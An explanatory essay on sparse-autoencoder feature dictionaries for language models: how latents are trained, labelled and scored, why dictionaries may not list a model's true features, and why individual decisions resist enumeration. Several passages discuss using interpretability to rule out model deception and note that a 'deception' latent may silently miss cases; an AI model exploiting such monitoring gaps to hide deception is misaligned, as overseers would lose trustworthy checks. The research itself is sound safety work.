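# Why individual model decisions cannot be enumerated the way dictionary features can

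## Features, decisions and what it means to enumerate them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Since about 2023, much of the field's effort has gone into dictionaries, which are long, fixed lists of internal units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the sound that the next line of a poem has to rhyme with. A researcher can go down the list, label every unit and grade the labels. Nobody has a list like that for a network's decisions. To find out why a model gave a particular answer, researchers analyse a single prompt, and they largely start again for the next one.

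How deep that difference goes depends a good deal on what "feature", "decision" and "enumerate" mean, and the field uses the first two loosely.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

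The model turns each token into a vector (a row of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, using units called neurons. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Without attention, information about Dallas could not reach the final "is", where the model has to predict a city.

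At that last position the model computes a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

"Austin" has the highest probability, but every other token also has a probability above zero. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

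Reading such a model neuron by neuron mostly fails, because single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a tiny network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially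 with $n$. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active together.

### Features and latents

A feature is a property or concept that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. If several features are active at strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and have directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$ "Texas" is a feature in this sense. Lindsey and colleagues found units for it active on the Dallas prompt, which does not contain the word "Texas". When they suppressed those units and switched on units for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

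No definition of "feature" settles every case, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. The choice of definition matters a lot for anyone trying to list features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, the list is endless, since combinations such as "cat plus car" qualify along with "cat" and "car". If only properties that humans understand count, the list omits anything a model has learned that people have not. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, and it also depends on a hypothetical network that nobody can examine.

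What researchers do have is dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations out of a few active units. Those units are its latents, and together they make up the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write the result as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ the strength with which latent $i$ fires. Once training ends the directions stay put. Only the strengths change from input to input, and most of them are zero. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the MLP layers compute, with 30 million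 latents.

Many papers also call the latents "features". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do so deliberately in *Circuit Tracing*, because they think the word better conveys these units' role in a computation. The distinction is still useful, because a latent named after one feature can respond to something else, as in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). A larger question is whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues left this open, though they took the recurrence of similar features across models as a hint that models do consist of them.

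### Decisions

A model makes a decision when, in a particular context, it produces one output where it could have produced another. Answering this prompt with "Austin" rather than another city is a decision. The word doesn't imply deliberation, and interpretability researchers already use it this way. Lindsey and colleagues write of the model's "decision to say Austin", and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents the method as a way to see, in part, how a model came to "decide on a particular output".

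Identifying a decision requires specifying the prompt, the output and the alternative. For example, "Why Austin and not Sacramento?" is mostly a question about the state, while "Why Austin and not Houston?" is about capitals, since both cities are in Texas.

Questions about individual decisions are also harder than questions about latents. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is association (do A and B go together?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is counterfactual (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). A latent's label typically rests on association, because it predicts which texts make the latent fire. Why the model said "Austin" here is a counterfactual question,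 and Joshi and colleagues argue that most claims at that level remain unverifiable without controlled supervision.

A decision also draws on many latents at once. In the dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained, on the order of a hundred latents are active at each token position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a count for whole prompts, using SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind: between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example changed their activation when the researchers swapped the prompt for an altered version. Most of those presumably matter very little, but somebody has to find out which. (A curious reader can try the Dallas prompt on the same model at Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models.)

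### Four conditions

Enumeration, in the sense that makes dictionaries attractive, asks for more than a finite number of items. It asks for four things.

1. The items are fixed before any new input arrives. This lets the work come to an end, and do so before anyone deploys the model.
2. A person or a program can label each item alone. The labour then grows with the number of items and not with the number of their combinations.
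3. One procedure can score every label. Researchers can hand the scoring to a machine and compare results across millions of items.
4. The list covers the domain. Only then does the absence of an item from the list say anything about its absence from the network.

Features can be enumerated because each one can be labelled on its own. Twenty features that are each either on or off need only twenty labels, but they can form $2^{20}$ patterns, a little over a million. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate" the space of activations unless it decomposes into independent components that people can understand one by one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general ordering: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. What the model does next depends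 on the pattern of active features, and a dictionary lists only the individual features.

At first sight, the "Texas" latent does well on the first three conditions. It was in the dictionary before anyone typed the Dallas prompt. Researchers can read the passages that make it fire, name it "Texas", and check that name against new passages, using the same routine as for any other latent. Coverage is much less certain, because the dictionary only approximates the activations and whatever it misses has no entry.

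The decision to say "Austin" is hard to enumerate because it did not exist until the prompt did. Replacing Dallas with Oakland creates a new decision, involving California and Sacramento. An account of either decision has to mention the city, the state and the request for a capital together, because none of them yields the answer alone. The claim that decisions "cannot be enumerated" needs qualifying, though, because a model has a finite vocabulary and accepts prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though extremely large. A coarser list is also possible, in which one entry covers every question of the form "capital of the state containing this city".

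### Why anyone wanted a complete list

The wish for a full inventory of features came from AI safety. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note by one of the field's founders, gives the kind of statement that safety researchers would like to make: "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot establish it. Tests estimate how a model behaves on average over some distribution of inputs, whereas "never" covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any that the testers tried. Written out, the claim is

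$$\text{for every input } x,\ \text{the model does not lie on } x,$$

and nobody can go through every $x$.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed listing a model's features, a finite set, instead of its unmanageable set of inputs. A complete list would give researchers a "universal quantifier" (the logician's "for all") over the basic units of the model's computation. It might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for, because someone reading a complete list does not need to know in advance what to look for. The obstacle was superposition. In a network without it, and with features lined up with neurons, listing the neurons would be enough to list the features. They therefore called any method that makes all the features listable a "solution to superposition".

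The most direct solution would be to build models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this and gave it up because training can favour a neuron with several meanings even when there is no superposition. Take four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token, and a single neuron that either fires or stays silent. If the neuron fires for just one feature, the model can assign all its probability to the right token in that case but must otherwise split it evenly among three tokens, for an average loss (the penalty that training minimises) of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The other main route was to leave the model as it is and learn a dictionary for it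 afterwards.

Olah called the hope of reaching "all model behavior" through a complete set of features vague and highly speculative, and the field has not united behind it since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey, lists the pursuit of complete mechanistic understanding as one of six research orientations. Another, "pragmatic" orientation aims at particular safety tasks.

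Elhage and colleagues also added a caveat to the 2022 proposal in a footnote. They did not think the goal should be to show that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, though a complete list of features would make that easy to say. A model that represents the world will represent the bad behaviour in it. It could hardly summarise *Othello* without some representation of Iago's lying. They hoped to make the subtler claim that all the "deceptive behavior" features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z", where a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce some behaviour.

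That claim begins with "all features", but a dictionary does not contain X, Y and Z. To fill them in, someone must already know, for instance, which circuits produce the model's answers to its users. The Dallas prompt is a harmless example of the same gap. A dictionary can show that the model has a "Texas" latent, but not whether the model went through Texas to reach Austin or repeated a phrase it had memorised. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace that one prompt to find out, and they saw evidence of both a two-step route and a shortcut. The safety claim therefore depends on the model's decisions as well as its features, and supporting it requires some way to generalise about both.

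Whether features and decisions differ in how they can be enumerated depends partly on what we compare. The "Texas" latent firing on the Dallas prompt is a single event, like the answer "Austin", and nobody tries to list all such firings in advance. Dictionaries list latents, which recur across prompts. Decisions may also fall into recurring kinds, each with its own mechanism, which researchers could list and label. It is unclear how much of the difference between features and decisions would remain if they did.

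## How a feature dictionary is listed, labelled and scored

To produce a labelled dictionary, researchers train the dictionary on a model's activations, have a language model write a description of each latent, and test each description on further passages of text. This process takes very little human work, which is why lists with millions of entries exist.

### Training the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires on an activation $\mathbf{x}$. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They write the encoder as

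$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

where the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the constant $b_i$ belong to latent $i$, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder adds up the latents' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ at these strengths to give the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions together to reduce one loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

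$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ because training could otherwise make the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

If every direction has length 1, the penalty is the sum of the strengths. Take the activation $(3, 4)$ and three latents with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Firing $(1, 0)$ at 3 and $(0, 1)$ at 4 rebuilds the activation exactly, and so does firing $(0.6, 0.8)$ alone at 5. The strengths add up to 7 with two latents and 5 with one, so training favours the single latent. The encoder then has to learn to keep the other two at zero. If each latent measured how far the activation extends in its direction,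 the three would fire at 3, 4 and 5, and the decoder would return $(6, 8)$ instead of $(3, 4)$.

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so one like $(0.6, 0.8)$ is only worth including if activations often point in that direction. The loss does not depend on whether the model processes the combination as one feature or two.

Because the penalty sums the strengths, training makes the latent fire too weakly. With $\lambda = 1$, firing it at 5 gives a loss of 5. Firing it at 4.5 gives a penalty of 4.5 and an error of 0.25, for a loss of 4.75. Training therefore settles on 4.5, which rebuilds the activation as $(2.7, 3.6)$, 10% too short.

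Two later designs avoid this by separating which latents fire from how strongly they fire. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$, leaves strengths above it unchanged, and sets those below it to zero. JumpReLU's penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. In the example, that count is 1 against 2, and lowering the strength from 5 to 4.5 no longer reduces the penalty.

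TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, whereas JumpReLU can use more for some tokens than for others. Both designs complicate training. Under TopK, a latent that is repeatedly not among the most active receives no training signal. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy, an extra loss term for rebuilding the activation using only latents that have been inactive for a while. JumpReLU's penalty is a count, which changes in jumps and has no usable gradient, so researchers have to approximate one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) still chose JumpReLU for *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of open dictionaries from Google, because it performs slightly better than the alternatives.

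Latents that never fire make a dictionary smaller than its nominal size. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads and adds to) halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had roughly 12 million working entries. The researchers expected better training to reduce the share of latents that never fire.

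### Writing the labels

A trained latent has only an index and a direction. To find out what it responds to, researchers run a lot of text through the model and record where the latent fires. They can then collect the passages where it fires most strongly and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open version of this pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They recorded activity over 10 million tokens, using dictionaries for two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, they showed a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath, and asked it for a short description. One latent fired on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and its label describes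 words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

The choice of snippets affects the label. When the larger model was given only the strongest examples for one latent, it produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the latent's whole range of activity produced a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television series *Buffy*. The broader label was much better at predicting where the latent fired. For another latent, the strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers, but the wider sample produced a vague description of prepositions and articles that was barely better than guessing. Across the 500 or so latents tested, sampling the whole range gave slightly higher scores than using only the strongest examples.

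Training fixes the list of latents, but how many of them researchers can label also depends on the text they run through the model. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% did not fire once in those 10 million tokens. Only 1% did not fire on the Pile, a collection closer to the dictionary's own training text.

Later work has tried to improve the labels. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) replaced the single request with an agent that proposes rival descriptions, writes prompts to test them and revises them, and found that this produced better labels than the one-shot method. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a structured language to make labels less vague and inconsistent than free text. These labels are as accurate as ordinary descriptions, but shorter and more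 uniform.

### Scoring the labels

A label is a guess about when a latent fires, so researchers can test it by using it to make predictions. The original method, simulation, comes from OpenAI's work on labelling neurons. Researchers give a language model the label and a passage, and it predicts how strongly the latent fires at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths and the real ones. The test is demanding and takes a lot of compute, since every token needs its own prediction.

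Paulo and colleagues reasoned that because a latent is inactive nearly all the time, predicting its activity mostly means predicting whether it fires. They proposed several tests that need less compute, of which detection and fuzzing are the most useful.

- In detection, the scoring model sees the label and some whole passages, and picks out those in which the latent fires. If the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, it should pick a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and leave out one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.
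- In fuzzing, the passages come with certain tokens marked, and the scoring model judges whether the marks are in the right places. Marks around "tight end" would be right. Marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on football coaches would be wrong, even though the sentence is about football.

For each latent, the researchers used 100 passages in which it fires and 100 in which it does not, so random guessing scores about 0.5. These are the median scores Paulo and colleagues reported:

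| What the labels describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latents of an untrained dictionary | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neurons of Gemma 2 9B (32 most active per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 16,000 latents, Gemma 2 9B | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 131,000 latents, Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 262,000 latents, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Trained latents clearly beat neurons, and larger dictionaries score higher than smaller ones. Labels written by people did no better than the automatic ones on these two tests (0.75 and 0.74, over 100 latents), so a lack of human insight probably isn't what limits the scores. Human labels scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 against 0.29.

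Still, a label that scores 0.74 is far from reliable, and the score is less impressive because the test used equal numbers of passages with and without the latent. Most latents fire in less than 0.1% of the text. Suppose a latent fires in one passage out of a thousand, and its label sorts 74% of both kinds of passage correctly. Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, someone using the label would find 74 of the 100 where the latent fires and wrongly pick out about 26,000 others. The passages without the latent were also easy to rule out because the researchers drew them at random. If a latent fires on "bank" only in financial writing, a label that just mentions the word "bank" would do well, since few random passages contain the word. Paulo and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest using passages from similar latents as a harder test.

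The tests can also disagree about a single label. One label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because predicting which part of an address activates the latent is much harder than recognising an address. Another label, for verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right sort of token but gave too little detail about the right sort of passage. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. When they compared the automatic scores with human ratings, fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

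### Sizes and costs

The largest dictionaries of 2024 were trained on closed models. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 34 million latents, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million for GPT-4. Since then, teams releasing open dictionaries have mostly aimed to cover more places in more models. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of 16k and 256k latents, and four selected layers in each model have dictionaries of up to a million.

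Several sets of dictionaries exist for Alibaba's models. Deng and colleagues (2026) released *Qwen-Scope*, with 14 groups of dictionaries for 7 model variants. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 16K and 65K latents on 14 GPUs. Even a self-trained set on a public model-sharing site, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, covers all 64 layers of its model with 40,960 latents each, 2.6 million in total. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page can browse some of these dictionaries as lists, opening a latent by its number, searching the labels or asking for a random entry.

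Labelling costs much less than scoring. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million latents costs $200. Scoring the same million with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $6,800 by fuzzing and $5,900 by detection. The most thorough form of simulation, which covers every token, would cost $187,000, or $2.2 million with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scoring model. At those rates, a dictionary of 34 million latents would cost about $6,800 to label and a little over $400,000 to score by both fuzzing and detection, which a large company could afford. Simulating every token with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost more than $70 million.

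Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe-SAIL* that the full process was too expensive even for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, partly because they wanted to compare several dictionaries before choosing one. They cut the cost in two places.

Before labelling any latents, the researchers filtered for those related to four subjects: pornography, politics, violence and terror. A language model rewrote queries on these subjects to remove the sensitive concept and keep everything else. In one pair, "terrorist organizations" occupying a military camp in a video game became "enemy forces". A latent passed the filter if it fired on more than 20% of the original queries and more than 75% of its firings were on the originals rather than the rewrites.

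Scoring used a simplified form of simulation. The scoring model judged only whether each of eight segments of a query would activate the latent, instead of predicting a strength for every token. This reduced the tokens it had to generate by about 55%, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the old ones. The result was a public database of 1,758 labelled latents.

Weng and colleagues also found that the number of safety-related latents depends heavily on how sparse the dictionary is. At one layer of the model, a TopK dictionary had 366 such latents with $k = 20$, 1,160 with $k = 200$, 264 with $k = 1{,}000$ and none with $k = 2{,}000$. Reconstruction error fell with each increase in $k$, so the most accurate dictionary was useless for finding safety-related latents. Researchers who want labels on a particular subject therefore can't pick a dictionary by training loss alone.

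Because the filter keeps only latents that passed a test for four known subjects, the database can't reveal unforeseen dangers, though a complete list might. The database's makers name deceptive alignment and self-replication among the concerns they have yet to cover.

### Why the pipeline scales

Researchers can label each latent separately, so they can split the work across as many machines as they have. But a dictionary of 34 million latents contains more than 500 trillion pairs, and labelling each pair at the price of a single latent would cost over $100 billion.

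Training and scoring are just as uniform. Training uses one loss for the whole dictionary and needs no human judgement about what the latents should represent. For Claude 3 Sonnet, this loss fell predictably as Templeton and colleagues used more computing power, so they could plan how many latents to train and for how long. The same scoring rule works for a latent that responds to brackets and one that responds to neuroscience. McDougall and colleagues scored their latents with a test much like detection, without human raters. Because every latent gets the same kind of score, researchers can compare whole dictionaries or discard the worst labels without reading them.

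Dictionaries that span several layers need much more compute, because a latent can write to every later layer. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. When latents are labelled separately, nobody checks whether two labels can be told apart. According to earlier work that Paulo and colleagues cite, a significant fraction of labels fail to distinguish a latent from others with similar directions. Scoring every latent the same way doesn't necessarily make the scores valid, and McDougall and colleagues say there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

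### What a label score leaves out

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test whether a label predicts *when* a latent fires. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 firings of a latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". The strongest were almost all references to the bridge, while the weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. So when this latent fires strongly, its concept is reliably present. It was harder to measure whether the latent fires every time the concept is present, and the researchers said they had no rigorous way to do so at scale. Knowing this matters a lot for safety work, because someone who sees that a "deception" latent hasn't fired would like to conclude that there is no deception.

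A latent's effect on the model's output can be easy to describe even when the inputs that activate it are not. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

They devised intervention scoring for such cases. The researchers turn a latent up while the model writes, and give the resulting text to a scoring model. The score is

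$$S = \text{average of}\ \big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

which is high if the altered text makes the label much easier to guess. A strong enough push can make any latent look meaningful, by forcing the model to say the same thing every time, so comparisons have to use pushes of equal strength. Scores on this test had a slight *negative* correlation with fuzzing scores. Many latents that seem obscure from the passages that activate them make sense once researchers look at what they do to the output.

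Intervention scoring, like the rest of the pipeline, handles one latent at a time and applies the same rule to all of them. The researchers applied an artificial push to each latent on 30 prompts, and the score measures the latent's average effect under those conditions. It does not measure the latent's contribution to a particular answer, where the latent fires at its natural strength alongside many others.

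An experiment by Weng and colleagues shows that labels with good scores can still leave a model's answer unexplained. They asked their model about the main function of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and recorded the activity of three latents with labels about adult content. For most of the sites, the latents' activity closely matched the model's answers. One exception was onlyfans.com, which the model confidently classed as an adult site even though all three latents were barely active. The researchers suggest that the model may have relied on latents they had not observed, or that it only weakly associates the site with explicit content. They could not tell from the labels which explanation was right, although the labels had simulation scores above 0.4, which is good by the usual test.

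## Whether a dictionary lists the model's own features

Researchers can always enumerate a dictionary's latents, because they choose the number of latents before training starts. A dictionary with 131,000 latents gives a numbered list of 131,000 entries even if none of them corresponds to anything the model uses. The list may therefore not enumerate the model's own features. Whether it does depends on the model.

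Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain that a dictionary would list the model's own features only if its units were canonical, meaning unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find a model's "true features". The evidence since then is mostly against this, although researchers disagree about how far dictionaries fall short.

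### How wide to make the list

When researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations, broad latents tend to split into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lower-case l. Someone studying spelling might want either the pair or a single "starts with L" latent.

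Wider dictionaries can also merge features that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle) as six directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. A dictionary of six latents reconstructs it by firing two latents at strength 1. A dictionary of nine can have one latent for each combination, so that only the "blue square" latent fires, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

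| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |

The nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss under either kind of sparsity penalty. If there is room for nine latents, training therefore favours the combinations, and the dictionary no longer lists "blue". Label scores would not reveal this, because the label "blue square" perfectly predicts when its latent fires.

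To see whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller dictionary on the directions of the first. The first had 49,152 latents for OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. The second had 2,304 "meta-latents", about four of which were active for each original latent. The "Albert Einstein" latent broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check such breakdowns, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

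The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that wide dictionaries partly recombine what narrow ones contain. But the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. Even a perfect breakdown would not prove that the model computes with the pieces, because it might compute with Einstein as a single unit.

A narrow dictionary leaves out information that a wider one captures. Leask and colleagues showed this by adding latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one, a method they call stitching. If the added latent carries information that the narrower dictionary lacks, the reconstruction error falls. If the narrower dictionary already has the information, the reconstruction counts it twice and the error usually rises. Latents with no close counterpart in the narrower dictionary tended to reduce the error.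 A dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's reconstructions were noticeably worse wherever that latent fired.

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have the same problem on a larger scale. A larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Researchers could get the model to produce facts for which they had found no latent, even in a dictionary of 34 million, and Templeton and colleagues speculated that the full number of features might be orders of magnitude higher. That inference assumes the model needs a separate direction for every fact it can produce. If it stores some knowledge in another form, missing features don't account for all the facts without a matching latent.

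Gao and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that a dictionary with unlimited width could learn one latent for each data point and reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent. This dictionary would be useless because each latent would fire only on the activation it had memorised, so it would list cases instead of features. The training loss does not show where this change happens between a few hundred latents and one per data point.

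### Latents with holes in them

Chanin and colleagues found a different failure, which they call feature absorption. A latent seems to represent a general property but does not activate in some cases where the property is present.

The researchers first produced the effect in a toy setting with four features at right angles and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four exactly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, as "short" occurs only where "starts with S" is also true. Latent 0 then fired for feature 0 except when feature 1 was present. Latent 1 fired for feature 1, and its direction had become the sum of both features.

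As with the blue square, firing one latent for "short and starts with S" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than firing two, and the reconstruction is just as good. Here, though, the general latent survives, so a researcher reading the list finds an entry for "starts with S" and has no reason to suspect that it misses some words that start with S.

Something very similar happens in Gemma-2-2B, where one early-layer latent looks like a detector for tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its firings are correct with how many S-words it catches, is 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" fires instead. That latent's direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the first latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount.

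When the researchers switched the "short" latent off, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. They then removed only the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the test. This time, switching the latent off made no significant difference, so the removed component had caused the earlier drop.

Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It became more common as dictionaries grew wider and sparser. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where the main latent does not fire at all and a single other latent dominates. First letters are unusually easy to test because anyone can check the right answer for every token, which nobody can do for deception. A more specific latent could sometimes fire in place of a "deception" latent, and the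 "deception" label would still score well on random passages.

### Training the same dictionary twice

If a dictionary uncovers features already in the model, training it again should give roughly the same list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training two dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

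Since latents come in no particular order, the researchers used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing that made the paired latents most similar. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoder directions as when they compared decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. The two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small open model, had about 33,000 latents each and shared 42% of them. The two for Llama 3 8B had 131,000 latents each and shared 30%.

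Even with nine dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. These "orphans" had lower label scores on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. Its closest match in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Anyone who trained only that other dictionary would have had no latent for these citations and no way to notice that it was missing.

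Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be treated as an exhaustive list of what the model uses. The overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew, so more latents seem unlikely to make the runs converge. Longer training increased the overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more stable features than the earlier results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one run reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Part of the difference from the earlier results probably comes from the smaller dictionaries, and part from a looser test that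 compared only decoder directions.

The unstable latents also mattered less. The researchers compared removing a set of stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, to make up for unstable latents firing less often. Removing the stable ones damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Labels for unstable latents tended to be about spelling and punctuation, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of labels for stable latents.

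The unstable latents share a region of activation space. Individually they rarely recur, but together the directions found in one run span much the same space as those found in another. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 were crowded into a single plane. The 80 came back in nearly every run, while the 20 came back about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

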